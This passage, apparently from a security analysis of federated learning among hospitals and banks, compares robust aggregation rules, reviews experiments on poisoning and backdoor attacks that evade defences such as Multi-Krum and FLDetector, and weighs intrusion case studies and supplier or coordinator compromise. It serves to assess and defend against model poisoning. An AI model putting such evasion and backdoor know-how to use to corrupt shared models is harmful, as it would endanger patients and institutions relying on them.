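where $N(i)$ is the set of the $n - f - 2$ updates closest to update *i*. The update with the lowest score, which is the one in the most crowded spot, becomes the group's update for that round, and the coordinator discards all the others. A variant called *Multi-Krum* selects several updates this way and averages them.

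Krum's guarantee requires that the $n - f - 2$ neighbours counted for each update include at least one honest one, even if all $f$ attackers are among them. So $n - f - 2$ must be greater than $f$, or $n > 2f + 2$. A federation therefore needs at least five members to tolerate one attacker and at least seven to tolerate two. Several federations built by institutions are too small for this guarantee.

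| Federation | Members | Values left per parameter after trimming one at each end | Attackers Krum can tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US weapons laboratories | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| The drug companies' run on molecular binding | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| The drug companies' run on protein structures | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Swift's trial | 13 | 11 | 5 |

With three members, the trimmed mean keeps only the middle value, or *median*, for each parameter, so most of what the members learned about it is lost. Krum is even more wasteful, since in a federation of five it discards four updates every round.

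Critics usually object to how much computation these rules need. Krum compares every pair of updates, each a very long list of numbers, which takes about 12.5 million comparisons for 5,000 phones but only 78 for 13 banks. A group of institutions can easily run the elaborate rules, but it has too few members for them to work well.

All three defences also require the coordinator to inspect individual updates, which secure aggregation is meant to prevent. In *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation*, Raggio, Bucher and colleagues (2026) tried to tell from visible updates whether a given patient's scans were in a hospital's training data. They scored between 0.92 and 0.99, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. With secure aggregation, the scores fell to between 0.23 and 0.56. They recommend both secure aggregation and a median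 rule, but they tested the two separately, and a coordinator that sees only the sum of the updates can't compute their median.

### An honest hospital can look like an attacker

Suppose four general hospitals and a children's hospital train a model together. Children's bodies differ from adults', so the children's hospital will often send the most extreme value for a parameter. A trimmed mean will discard many of those values, and Krum will hardly ever select the hospital's update. The model will work worse on children as a result, even though the hospitals presumably federated in part to cover a wider range of patients.

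When only a few institutions take part, the coordinator has little evidence for judging whether an update is poisoned. With thousands of phones, it can learn how much honest updates usually vary, and it loses almost nothing if it wrongly discards one. With five hospitals, it can compare each one with only four others, and wrongly discarding one removes a fifth of the group. However, it sees the same named members in every round and can ask a hospital why its updates look odd.

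Some rules cope with uneven data much better than others. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared them without any attack, on a photograph-recognition task with 1,000 clients whose data differed. The plain average, norm bounding and the trimmed mean all reached 86.6% accuracy, Multi-Krum 86.2%, the median 84.2% and Krum only 46.9%. These figures suggest that a coordinator should avoid Krum in its original form, but they are a weaker guide to the other rules in a group of five, where one unusual member is a much larger part of the whole.

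An attacker who does a little harm at a time could also hide among the ordinary differences between hospitals' scanners. When Raggio and colleagues mixed 10% noise into one hospital's scans, the median no longer did consistently better than the plain average. They suggest that this much noise may be hard to distinguish from those differences.

### What the experiments on phones found

Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated phones, using 34,000 clients for FEMNIST (handwritten characters), 1,000 for CIFAR10 (small photographs) and 5,000 for Purchase (shopping records). In their introduction, they report the following accuracies with the plain average.

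| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The paper's results section gives different figures for FEMNIST in the same settings. Accuracy without an attack is 82.3%, model poisoning lowers it by about 2 percentage points instead of 10, and data poisoning lowers it by about 5 instead of 2. Swapping the labels on the two attacks wouldn't explain the discrepancy. The difference matters because elsewhere the paper describes a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% as significant for a deployed system. If the introduction is right, model poisoning at the paper's own practical limit lowers accuracy by more than that on two of the three datasets, which is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that the plain average is highly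 robust.

They score each run by the highest accuracy the model reached in any round, even though they say that with the plain average, the model stops learning as soon as the coordinator selects one compromised client. With 50 clients per round and 0.01% of them compromised, a run of 500 rounds has a 92% chance of including one, usually within the first 200 rounds. The reported accuracy therefore seems to come largely from the model before a compromised client was first selected. A coordinator that kept old versions could go back to that model, but one that released the final version would release a ruined model. In a federation of hospitals, a compromised member takes part from the first round, so there might be no good version to go back to unless the attacker waited.

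The data-poisoning figures, by contrast, probably overstate that threat, because the attackers had up to about a thousand times as many records as an honest phone. That is ten times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical.

Their case is much stronger once the coordinator uses any of the robust rules. At the practical limits, no attack lowered accuracy by more than about 1 point on any dataset with norm bounding, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean. Even with 1% of clients compromised, ten or a hundred times the limits, most losses stayed below 1 point. They also ran the strongest model-poisoning attacks for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients compromised, to check whether small effects added up. Accuracy was unaffected with Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean, and fell by less than 5 points with norm bounding. For a large phone service, norm bounding seems to be enough protection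 against untargeted attacks, and it takes little more computation than a plain average.

Shejwalkar and colleagues credit this robustness to the coordinator sampling only a few clients in each round, which is right for the plain average, where one selected attacker is enough to ruin the model. Under norm bounding, however, the protection comes from the attacker's tiny share, because the expected shift depends on that share and not on how many clients the coordinator samples. In a federation of institutions, even one compromised member makes up a larger share.

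### Experiments with compromised institutions

None of the recent experiments quite matches the case of a skilled attacker who fully controls one hospital or bank and faces a coordinator with a robust rule, but several come close. Fime, Samiha and colleagues (2026), in *Secure yet fragile*, and Raggio and colleagues both study small groups of hospitals. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning with A Pill*, test more sophisticated attacks against many defences, in larger groups. Dao and colleagues simulate consumer devices, but about one of the ten clients in each round is an attacker, so each round resembles one in a ten-member federation with one malicious member.

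| Study | Clients | Under attack | Defence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fime and colleagues, backdoor | 5 | 1 (20%) in their threat model | None | With the plain average, the trigger worked on 71% to 100% of images, but ordinary accuracy collapsed |
| Raggio and colleagues, untargeted | 4 | 1 (25%) | Median | The largest error at any hospital fell from 842 units to 131 |
| Guo and colleagues, untargeted | 50 | 10 (20%) | Multi-Krum or trimmed mean | The error rate rose from about 12% to 61% with Multi-Krum and 38% with the trimmed mean |
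| Dao and colleagues, backdoor | 100, with 10 per round | 10 (10%) | Norm bounding or trimmed mean | The trigger worked on 49% of images with norm bounding and 83% with the trimmed mean |

Fime and colleagues trained models that match medical images with written descriptions. Most of their tests concern an attacker who alters the images shown to a finished model, which isn't poisoning. Their one poisoning test is a backdoor. Under the plain average, the trigger worked 99.9% of the time on images of colon tissue, but accuracy on ordinary images dropped from 85% to 19%, so any hospital that tested the model would reject it. The trigger's success rate and the reduced accuracy were identical at all three strengths of attack, which suggests that the model was giving nearly the same answer to everything.

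Fime and colleagues repeated the test with FedProx, a version of federated training that keeps each client's model close to the shared one, and got a less dramatic but more worrying result. The trigger still worked between 51% and 56% of the time, but accuracy on the colon images stayed at about 76%, as good as without the attack, so the members could have checked the model's accuracy without noticing anything wrong.

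Raggio and colleagues tested poisoning on a model that turns brain MRI scans into artificial CT scans, which doctors can use to plan radiotherapy. Four hospitals trained the model over 20 rounds. In each test, the researchers corrupted one hospital's scans with random noise and measured the model's average error at the other hospitals in Hounsfield units, the scale on which CT scanners record density. Without poisoning, the errors ranged from 69 to 119 units when the hospitals' updates were combined by plain averaging.

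When Raggio and colleagues replaced all the scans at the largest of four hospitals with noise, the errors at the other three rose to between 740 and 790 units, and the model was useless. Doing the same at the two smallest hospitals raised the errors elsewhere to between 183 and 249. The researchers attribute the difference to the amount of data each hospital contributes. The largest had 29 of the 79 patients, and the smallest had 14.

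The median repaired most of this damage. With the largest hospital fully poisoned, the error at one of the others was still about 30 units higher than normal. At a fifth hospital, which had taken no part in training, the error was 131 instead of 109. The researchers warn that routine checks may miss such errors, because the scans still look anatomically plausible while the density values used to calculate radiation doses are wrong. Small differences between these figures mean little, because each hospital set aside only about three to six patients for testing.

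This was technically data poisoning, because the hospital's software ran normally. But replacing all of a hospital's scans would require deep access to its systems. The noise wasn't designed to defeat the median, and an attacker who controlled the training system could do at least as much harm, probably more.

Guo and colleagues describe a more careful attack, which concentrates the poison in a small part of the neural network and makes the rest of the update resemble an honest one. Multi-Krum compares updates by distance, and the malicious updates were about as close to the others as honest updates were, and sometimes closer. The figures in the table are for small pictures of clothing, spread unevenly over the clients, and for one of the four existing attacks that the method strengthens. With 5 attackers instead of 10, the error rate was 34% under Multi-Krum and 18% under the trimmed mean.

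The same experiments included FLDetector, a defence that looks for clients whose updates don't fit with what they sent in earlier rounds. It should suit institutions, which take part in every round and build up a long record. But with 10 attackers, the error rate was 82%, and the attack did as well without the new method as with it.

Guo and colleagues report similar results in what they call a cross-device system, but we can learn little about phones from that test. They selected 40% of the clients in each round and left the proportion of attackers high, so a typical round still included several. *XFED* is closer to a phone service, with 10,000 clients and 100 selected per round, but its lowest share of attackers is 1%, or an average of one per round.

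Nayak (2024), in *Differentially Private Federated Learning with Byzantine-Robust Aggregation*, simulated 20 banks or hospitals, 5 of them hostile. Each hostile client reversed its honest update and doubled it. If all the honest updates were alike, the 15 honest clients would contribute 0.75 of a normal step and the hostile ones would subtract 0.5, so the model would learn at a quarter of its usual speed. Accuracy fell from 84% to 68% with the plain average, but only to 77% with a trimmed mean. When the clients also added random noise to their updates to protect privacy, the trimmed mean lost its accuracy advantage because the noise made honest and hostile values harder to tell apart. The data were artificial and the attack was simple, so this is weak evidence about real banks, but it suggests that privacy measures may weaken a robust aggregation rule.

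The most relevant results for backdoor attacks come from Dao and colleagues, who used a small fixed pattern as the trigger, poisoned about a third of each training batch and left the updates at their natural size. The trigger worked 58% of the time under the plain average, more often under the trimmed mean, and 5% of the time under Krum. When the attackers enlarged their updates and attacked in a single round, norm bounding and the trimmed mean stopped them almost completely, but Krum failed because the attackers' updates were so similar that they formed the tightest cluster. A lone hospital couldn't exploit that weakness because it has no accomplices sending similar updates. It could still use the first, slower attack, which norm bounding and the trimmed mean did little to stop.

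The number of compromised clients also affects how far the results of Guo and colleagues apply to a small federation. Ten clients out of 50 is the same share as one hospital out of five, but compromising ten would take ten break-ins. The attackers in their study also pool data from all ten clients to estimate what an honest update looks like. An attacker who controlled one hospital would have only that hospital's patient data and would probably make a worse forgery, although the coordinator would have only four honest updates to compare it with.

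## Breaking into a bank or hospital and staying there

An attacker who controls the training system at one hospital in five has a lot of influence over the shared model, so the risk of poisoning depends heavily on how hard it is to gain that control. Shejwalkar and colleagues think it is very hard for an outsider, arguing that professionals maintain an institution's software and that large data breaches are brief and allow only theft. Accounts of real break-ins clearly contradict the claim that intruders only steal. The evidence is more mixed on how long intruders stay and how well institutions maintain their software.

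### What the intruder has to do

Suppose an outsider wants to poison the three banks' fraud detector through Bank C. The attack has five stages.

| Stage | What the intruder needs | Usual defences at an institution | How phones differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting in | One working login or one unpatched flaw | Patching, staff training, and multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) | The same trick has to work on 100,000 devices |
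| Reaching the training machine | A path to it from the first computer | Separate network zones, limited permissions | The attacker has to break out of one app and into another |
| Changing something | Permission to alter the records, the training code or the update | Restricted accounts, checks on software changes | The attacker needs full control of the device |
| Staying | Access, or an altered program, that lasts for enough rounds | Monitoring software, review of logs | The malicious code has to survive app updates and malware scans |
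| Avoiding notice | Updates and local records that look normal | Audits, tests of the model, questions from the coordinator | Hardly anyone examines a single phone |

An attacker who compromises phones repeats one attack many times and can automate most of it. Breaking into Bank C only has to succeed once, but much of the work is manual because every bank's network is laid out differently and the intruder has to learn the layout from inside.

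An intruder must succeed at five stages in a row, which seems to support Shejwalkar and colleagues' argument. With a 50% chance at each stage, an attempt on one bank would work about 3% of the time. But an attacker who tried every bank in a 13-bank federation would have about a one-in-three chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent. In practice they wouldn't be, because a bank that catches an intruder may warn the others.

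The intruder may also be able to buy access to the network instead of breaking in. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises a year of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Some criminals specialise in getting into networks and hand their access to other groups. The median hand-off time fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group often installs the second group's tools during the original break-in. This trade mainly serves ransomware gangs, who can use access to almost any company. A poisoner needs access to one of a few specific institutions, so suitable access may not be for sale.

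At the third stage, the intruder may not need the complete control that Shejwalkar and colleagues associate with model poisoning. Someone who reaches a hospital's image archive but not its training machine could alter the records instead. *Cybersecurity considerations for radiology departments involved with artificial intelligence* (Kelly, Quinn and colleagues, 2023) warns that an attacker could tamper with the labels on medical data, and that the harm might become apparent only when someone tests the finished model. It also describes a 2019 demonstration in which researchers used malware to add or remove signs of disease in 3D scans. This would be data poisoning, with all its limits, but the intruder could choose which records to change and how many.

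How long the intruder has to stay depends on how many rounds the attack needs. Under norm bounding, an attacker who controls one of five hospitals for a single round can push the model about four times as far as one who controls 0.01% of the phones for 500 rounds.

Later rounds of honest training may gradually undo the effect of poisoning, as Shejwalkar and colleagues observe about attacks that someone sets up only once. A short intrusion is therefore most dangerous near the end of training, when few honest rounds remain. The intruder doesn't have to stay logged in, because an altered training program will keep sending poisoned updates until somebody replaces it.

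### A year inside Bangladesh Bank

The theft from Bangladesh's central bank shows how far a patient intruder can get. An FBI affidavit released by the U.S. Department of Justice describes the sequence of events.

- **October 2014:** The hackers began researching banks in Bangladesh online.
- **January and February 2015:** Posing as a job applicant, they emailed the bank's employees a link to a CV. At least three of the bank's computers tried to download the malicious file behind it.
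- **March 2015:** They had a backdoor on the network, which disguised its traffic as ordinary encrypted communication.
- **20 January 2016:** They installed a second backdoor, which ran in a computer's memory to avoid leaving files behind, and changed a firewall to let their commands in.
- **29 January 2016:** They moved to the system that handled the bank's payment messages on the Swift network.
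- **Early February 2016:** They sent forged orders to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where Bangladesh Bank held an account. They tried to take nearly $1 billion and got away with about $81 million.

The hackers also tampered with the bank's own records. Fortune (2016) reports that the defence company BAE Systems found malware designed to slightly change the code of the bank's payment software. The hackers could then delete outgoing requests from the database, intercept confirmations, alter the recorded balances and manipulate the printer that produced paper copies. BAE Systems' *Two bytes to $951m* (2016) describes the tools as custom-made and easy to reconfigure for similar attacks.

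The hack of Bangladesh Bank was exposed when a printer suddenly stopped printing records one morning in February, according to ISACA's *Lessons Learned From the Bangladesh Bank Heist*. Investigators recovered part of the malware by luck. The hackers had set it to erase itself at 6 a.m. on 6 February, but staff had shut down the server the day before, and the instruction failed when they restarted it.

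So intruders can change an institution's infrastructure and try to make its records look normal. Rewriting a bank's payment database and falsifying its printouts takes much the same skills as replacing a model update and falsifying the training log. It is less clear whether intruders could stay long enough to poison a model. The hackers spent about eleven months inside the network after installing the first backdoor, but only about a week on the payment system. A poisoner might have to stay on the equivalent machine for much longer, with more chances of making a mistake like the one with the printer.

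Bangladesh Bank was also an easy target. ISACA says nobody monitored its Swift computers, which were connected to the open internet, and the network had no firewall. (The firewall the hackers changed was presumably on an individual machine.) A bank in a federated learning trial today is probably better defended.

But the same hackers adapted when a bank worked differently. A bank in Vietnam stored its payment messages as PDF files on another company's server, and its staff opened them with Foxit Reader. The affidavit describes malware that ran whenever an employee tried to open one of these files. If the file recorded a forged payment, the malware edited it before passing it to the real Foxit Reader, so the employee noticed nothing. To build this malware, the hackers had to learn how the bank's staff did their daily work, and a poisoner would have to do the same.

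They didn't always succeed. At some other banks, staff detected the intrusion before any money left, or the banks eventually got the transfers reversed.

### Other intrusions that changed systems

Change Healthcare, which processes insurance claims and payments across the US health system, suffered a much faster attack. Witty (2024), chief executive of its parent company, UnitedHealth Group, told Congress that on 12 February 2024 criminals used stolen login details to enter a remote-access portal that did not have multi-factor authentication. They moved through the company's systems, copied data and released ransomware nine days later. Bloomberg Government's *UnitedHealth Hack Put Data of One in Three Americans at Risk* reports that nobody detected them for more than a week.

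The SolarWinds intrusion, discovered in December 2020, lasted longer and involved more skilful tampering. Russian state hackers entered the company's network by September 2019 and altered the process that turned its source code into finished software. SolarWinds then unknowingly sent its customers updates containing a backdoor, and up to 18,000 of them installed one. The tampering continued for months while the company's developers worked as normal. An attacker poisoning a model at a bank has a similar task, since the training program should appear to run as usual while it sends out poisoned model updates.

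Kutscher describes espionage groups that have stayed inside networks for more than a year. They break into *edge devices*, such as the routers and remote-access equipment that connect an organisation to the internet, because these usually can't run the monitoring software that protects ordinary computers. One backdoor used on such devices, BRICKSTORM, often survives restarts and attempts to remove it.

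| Intrusion | Way in | Time before discovery | What the intruders changed | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh Bank | Emails with a link to a fake CV | About a year | Payment software, records, printouts and firewall settings | A printer stopped working |
| Change Healthcare | A stolen login, with no second check | Nine days | They released ransomware on the company's systems | The ransomware took effect |
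| SolarWinds | Never publicly established | About 15 months | The process for building its software | A customer, the security firm FireEye, investigated its own break-in |
| BRICKSTORM cases | Network devices with little monitoring | Nearly 400 days in some cases | Software on the devices | Kutscher describes no individual discovery |

BRICKSTORM is good evidence that intruders can stay for a long time, but weaker evidence that they can poison a model. A hacked router lets them capture passwords and read unencrypted traffic, but they would still have to use those passwords to reach the training machine. Kutscher also reports that ransomware groups now attack *hypervisors*, the software that runs many virtual computers on one physical machine. This is more worrying for a federation, because an intruder who controls a hypervisor can bypass the defences on all the virtual computers it runs,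 possibly including the training system.

### How long a typical intruder stays

These cases are exceptional, and Shejwalkar and colleagues could reply that most intrusions are much shorter. Security firms call the time between a break-in and its discovery *dwell time*. The table compares Kutscher's figures for 2025 with a 150-day training run, which is roughly the time the drug companies expected between starting their second run and receiving the models.

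| Intrusions that Mandiant investigated | Dwell time | Share of a 150-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all cases | 14 days | 9% |
| Median for espionage, and for North Koreans who get hired as IT workers | 122 days | 81% |
| BRICKSTORM | Nearly 400 days | All of it |

The overall median and the long-term trend both support Shejwalkar and colleagues. The median was 146 days in 2015 and 10 days in 2023, according to a press report reposted by Fixed Intel. Even after two years of increases, organisations discover intruders far sooner than they did a decade ago. Mandiant (2026) attributes the latest increase largely to a subset of intruders who stay longer, often on edge devices.

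But the median is a poor guide to how long a poisoner could stay. Ransomware gangs announce themselves, because a victim who doesn't know about the attack won't pay. The attackers at Change Healthcare chose to reveal themselves after nine days, so we can't tell how long they could have stayed hidden. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) found ransomware in 48% of breaches, which must pull the median down considerably. A poisoner who wants to stay hidden is more like a spy than an extortionist, so 122 days is a better estimate than 14. That estimate is still imperfect, because it covers only intrusions that somebody eventually found, at organisations that called in Mandiant.

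Many victims also learn about an intrusion from somebody else: in 2025, organisations found the first evidence themselves in only 52% of Mandiant's cases. A federation might discover a poisoning attack even less often, because outsiders such as the police or a security firm can notice stolen data for sale but are unlikely to notice that a fraud detector has become slightly worse.

Long intrusions are also harder to investigate once discovered. Kutscher points out that many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so they can't reconstruct how a 400-day intrusion began. A federation in that position wouldn't know which rounds the intruder had poisoned or which old version of the model was safe to restore. Keeping old models would help only if the members also kept enough records to date the break-in.

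### How often banks and hospitals suffer breaches

Verizon collected data on more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries from October 2024 to November 2025. Its figures for the two sectors are below.

| | Finance and insurance | Health care |
|---|---|---|
| Security incidents | 3,809 | 1,492 |
| Incidents with confirmed disclosure of data | 1,300 | 1,438 |
| Breaches involving outsiders | 88% | 81% |
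| Breaches with a financial motive | 98% | 99% |
| Breaches with an espionage motive | 3% | 2% |
| Entry through a software flaw | 22% | 20% |
| Entry through phishing | 20% | 14% |
| Entry through misused login details | 15% | 11% |

These numbers show that break-ins at such organisations are common, but they aren't rates, because Verizon doesn't know how many banks and hospitals its contributors' data covers. Many of the victims may also be small clinics or brokers that would never join a federation. Other firms' figures are no easier to interpret. Finance made up 14.6% of the organisations in Mandiant's investigations, while IBM's *X-Force Threat Intelligence Index 2026* (2026) reports that finance and insurance accounted for 27% of the incidents its team handled. The figures probably differ because the two firms have different clients.

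Most breaches would also be useless to a poisoner. A criminal who copies a customer database has usually not touched the system that trains a model, and may not know that it exists. In any given year, a bank must be far less likely to have an outsider gain control of its training system than to suffer some breach, but nobody seems to have measured the chance of such a takeover.

### How well institutions maintain their software

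Banks and hospitals surely employ professionals to maintain their software, as Shejwalkar and colleagues assume, but those people don't always keep up with the work.

Verizon tracked how organisations dealt with flaws that attackers are known to use, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists in a public catalogue. In 2025, organisations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to fix one completely rose from 32 to 43 days, and the median organisation had 50% more of them to deal with. As a rough example, an organisation that fixed 38 of 100 such flaws in the first year would have fixed 39 of 150 in the second, leaving 111 open instead of 62.

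Those figures cover organisations of every kind, and banks may do better than average. Attackers got in through software flaws in 31% of all breaches, but in only 22% of those in finance and 20% in health care. The lower shares are consistent with better patching in both sectors, but other ways in could also be more common there.

Even an institution that installs every patch immediately can be breached, because Kutscher estimates that attackers now start using a flaw, on average, seven days before its maker releases a fix. A single lapse can also let an intruder in, however well the institution maintains its other systems. Roll Call's *Change Healthcare lacked safeguards even as it gave security advice* (2024) reports that UnitedHealth required multi-factor authentication throughout the company and that Change Healthcare recommended it to others. The attackers got in through a portal that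 didn't have it.

Hospitals seem to have more security weaknesses than banks. Kelly and colleagues say that health care lags behind other leading industries in security, and they advise hospitals to learn from finance and defence. They blame years of underinvestment, which has left hospitals dependent on old, unsupported software such as Windows 7. Hospitals can't simply replace this software because many medical devices rely on it. Some hospitals also have "flat" networks, in which one device can communicate with almost any other. On such a network, an intruder who gets into an office computer faces few further barriers to reaching the training machine.

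The training machine may also be less well protected than the systems an institution considers essential. A bank watches its payment system closely because a fault there stops its business, but a model that researchers are still testing may run on a server that few people outside the project know about. Kelly and colleagues note that machine-learning projects usually rely on many open-source packages, some of which load others, so a hospital can lose track of what it is running and miss a known flaw. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) offers some indirect support. Of the types of software it compared, development tools had the highest share of machines with unfixed flaws from the CISA catalogue. Tenable sells products for managing such flaws, so it benefits if the problem looks serious, and its comparison doesn't single out machine learning.

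This weakness should shrink as a project matures. A bank that uses a shared model to block real payments has good reason to protect the training system as carefully as the payment system. An intruder's best opportunity seems to come early, when an institution has connected a research server to an outside federation but has not yet decided who is responsible for the server's security.

AI has since made maintenance harder. Verizon's data end in November 2025, and its researchers attributed that year's rise in exploited flaws more to slow patching than to attackers' use of AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026). They expected newer models to make things worse. In May 2026 Tenable warned that models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos might find flaws faster than organisations could fix them. Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes a similar imbalance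 that already exists, with far more flaws being reported but no more capacity to fix them. The backlog forced some programmes that accept these reports to close, including those of the software project cURL and the security company HackerOne.

Finding flaws also helps defenders, because software makers can only fix the flaws they know about. But an institution benefits only after it installs the fix. A hospital that has to test every change against its medical equipment will be slow to install it, and attackers can study the published fix in the meantime. More discoveries may make well-staffed banks safer and leave understaffed hospitals more exposed.

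### Why not simply steal the money?

Most intruders deep inside a bank would rather steal money or demand a ransom than corrupt a model, because both pay sooner and more reliably. Nearly all the intruders in Verizon's data wanted money. This is the best reason to think poisoning will be rare, and it holds even if software is poorly maintained.

The exception is an intruder who can profit from a shared fraud detector's mistakes. The Bangladesh Bank theft illustrates how that might happen. The hackers controlled the sending bank's payment system but still failed to get most of the money they sought. A bank in Sri Lanka, for example, stopped a $20 million transfer after it arrived. If the banks along the route had shared a model for spotting anomalous payments, like the one in Swift's trial, it would have been another obstacle. Hackers who had already waited for months inside a member bank might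 have found it worthwhile to train that model to ignore their transfers. Poisoning would then be a step in the theft rather than an alternative to it. The intruder could also check the result in private, since every member receives the shared model.

Poisoning would not have removed the other obstacles, though. Staff can still query a strange payment, and a bank rarely relies on just one model. The attackers would also need to stay undetected until the federation put the poisoned model into use, which might take months.

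An organised fraud group could sometimes earn more from a weakened detector than from ransom, judging by what ransomware victims pay. Verizon found that 69% of victims paid nothing and that the median payment among the rest was $139,875. A fraudster would exceed that with 156 undetected payments of $900. However, a large bank would no doubt face a much higher demand than the median victim, and the fraudster would have to pay for accounts to receive the money. The group would have to choose between ransom and poisoning, or at least poison the model first, because a ransom note brings in investigators who may remove the altered software and restore an older model.

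Verizon's percentages imply only about 39 espionage breaches in finance and 29 in health care, but state spies are the intruders most likely to stay through a whole training run. Most of them would probably rather steal from a federation than poison it. A spy inside one of the drug companies would receive a valuable shared model every round, and tampering with the model would put that access at risk.

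Sabotage becomes more plausible when a state wants to do harm and can accept losing its access, for instance during a conflict. Some state hackers carry out both theft and sabotage. The U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks* attributes the Bangladesh theft and a destructive attack on Sony Pictures to the same group. A federation such as the one between the US weapons laboratories would be an obvious target for a hostile state, though presumably also one of the hardest to enter.

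### Whether it has happened

None of the intrusions described here involved federated learning, and the poisoning experiments on groups of hospitals and banks were all simulations. The case that an outsider could poison a real federation therefore rests on what intruders have done to other systems. In 2023, Kelly and colleagues reported a similar gap in medical imaging, where no attacker was known to have altered scans in the way researchers had demonstrated four years earlier.

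The lack of known cases should make us only slightly less worried. Few institutional federations have trained models that anyone relies on, so attackers have had little to gain. A careful attack might also never be discovered. Even if an institution found one, it might not appear in breach statistics, because Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if someone obtained data without authorisation. An intrusion that altered a model but took no data would not count, which is one reason breaches seem to be only about theft.

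## Shared software, the platform vendor and the coordinator

An attacker who breaks into one hospital controls only that hospital's updates. But the members of a federation usually run the same federated learning software, often from one company, and all send their updates to one coordinator. An attacker who compromises the software, the company or the coordinator may not have to break into a hospital.

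NVIDIA's NVFlare is the clearest example, because the three US weapons laboratories and Apheris' networks depend on it, and Duality, another platform company, has built on it. A serious flaw in NVFlare could therefore affect federations that have no members in common.

### What an attacker gains at each point

| What the attacker compromises | What they gain | Can a robust aggregation rule help? |
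|---|---|---|
| One member's credentials | The ability to send updates in that member's name | Yes, to a degree |
| One member's training system | That member's updates, and sight of its data | Yes, to a degree |
| The software that every member installs | Potentially every member's updates, and the server too if it runs the same software | No |
| The key that vouches for everyone's identity | The ability to pose as any member, or as the server | No |
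| The coordinator | The shared model itself | No, because the coordinator applies the rule |

The coordinator identifies each member only by its credentials. In NVFlare, a project administrator creates a *root certificate authority*, in effect a master key for certifying every party, and uses it to issue each party a "startup kit" containing a certificate and a private key. NVIDIA acknowledges that the system's security depends on how safely people distribute and store these kits. An attacker who copied one hospital's kit might be able to send poisoned updates without accessing the hospital's training system. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume a model poisoner must control that system completely. The coordinator could notice two machines using the same hospital's credentials. The certificates expire after 360 days, which is longer than many training runs.

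A compromised software release reaches further because NVFlare supplies the programs for both the members and the server. The attacker could make every hospital's client alter its updates slightly and report normal results. Each organisation sets its own rules for which training jobs it accepts, so a hospital could refuse a suspicious job from the server. Those rules protect the hospital only if the software that enforces them has not been compromised.

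An attacker who controls the coordinator can ignore the members' updates and send out any model they like. They could also leave out one hospital's updates or send different models to different members (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, *ExclaveFL*, 2024). For example, thirteen banks might all receive a working fraud detector, with a backdoor in only one bank's copy. The banks could catch this with little effort by comparing *hashes* (short digital fingerprints) of the models they received, provided they used a channel the coordinator doesn't control.

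### Ten hospitals and one supplier

Suppose ten hospitals train a model together, and each has a 5% chance of losing control of its training system to an outsider during the run. Suppose also that their software supplier has a 1% chance of sending all ten a compromised version. Both figures are invented for illustration. If the break-ins at the hospitals are independent of one another, then

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%,$$

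$$P(\text{at least six}) = \sum_{k=6}^{10} \binom{10}{k}\, 0.05^k\, 0.95^{10-k} \approx 0.00028\% .$$

Six hospitals are a majority, and a hostile majority can defeat any rule that relies on agreement among the updates. Separate break-ins would produce a hostile majority in about one run in 360,000. A breach of the supplier would produce one in every 100 runs, so it is roughly 3,600 times as likely to be the cause.

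| Chance of a break-in at each hospital | At least one hospital | At least six, independently | All ten, through the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 1 in 5 billion | 1% |
| 5% | 40% | 1 in 360,000 | 1% |
| 20% | 89% | 1 in 157 | 1% |

Adding the supplier raises the chance that an attacker controls at least one hospital only slightly, from 40.1% to 40.7% in the middle row. But the supplier accounts for almost all the risk that an attacker controls a majority of hospitals. Even if poor defences gave every hospital a 20% chance of a break-in, the supplier would still be the more likely cause of losing a majority.

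The comparison overstates the danger of separate break-ins. Six independent intrusions would probably come from several attackers with different aims, most of whom would steal data and leave the model alone. An attacker who compromises the supplier controls all ten hospitals at once and can coordinate their updates.

Real break-ins aren't fully independent even without a common supplier. Several hospitals may have the same unpatched router, for example, or an attack on one may prompt the others to tighten security. A bad release might also miss some of the ten hospitals if they are slow to install updates. And a 1% risk of compromise may be far too high for a careful supplier. But at 5% per hospital, the supplier's risk would have to fall below 1 in 360,000 before separate break-ins became the more likely route to a majority.

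An attacker who targets the coordinator needs only one break-in. If the coordinator is no better defended than one of the hospitals, the attacker has a 5% chance of succeeding.

### Published flaws in the frameworks

Nobody seems to have measured how often attackers compromise a federated learning supplier, but public records show that the frameworks have had serious flaws. Vulnerability databases usually score flaws from 0 to 10, with 9 and above counting as critical.

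| Framework | Component | Kind of flaw | Severity | Advisory and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVFlare | Utilities module | Unsafe deserialization | 9.8 | June 2022 |
| NVFlare | Certificate module | Unsafe deserialization | 9.8 | July 2022; fixed in 2.1.2 |
| NVFlare | Messages between machines | Unsafe deserialization | 9.8 | August 2022; fixed in 2.1.4 |
| NVFlare | Dashboard | Authorisation bypass | 9.8 | April 2026; fixed in 2.7.2 |
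| NVFlare | FOBS message format | Unsafe deserialization | 8.8 | April 2026; fixed in 2.7.2 |
| NVFlare | Software development kit | Disclosure of information | 6.5 | April 2026; fixed in 2.7.2 |
| FATE | Decision-tree training | Disclosure of information | 7.5 | June 2022; affects versions up to 1.4.2 |
| FATE | Message broker | Data sent to the wrong session | 1.3 | July 2026; no fix listed by mid-November |
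| FedML | Server | Unsafe deserialization | Moderate | April 2026; the vendor did not respond |

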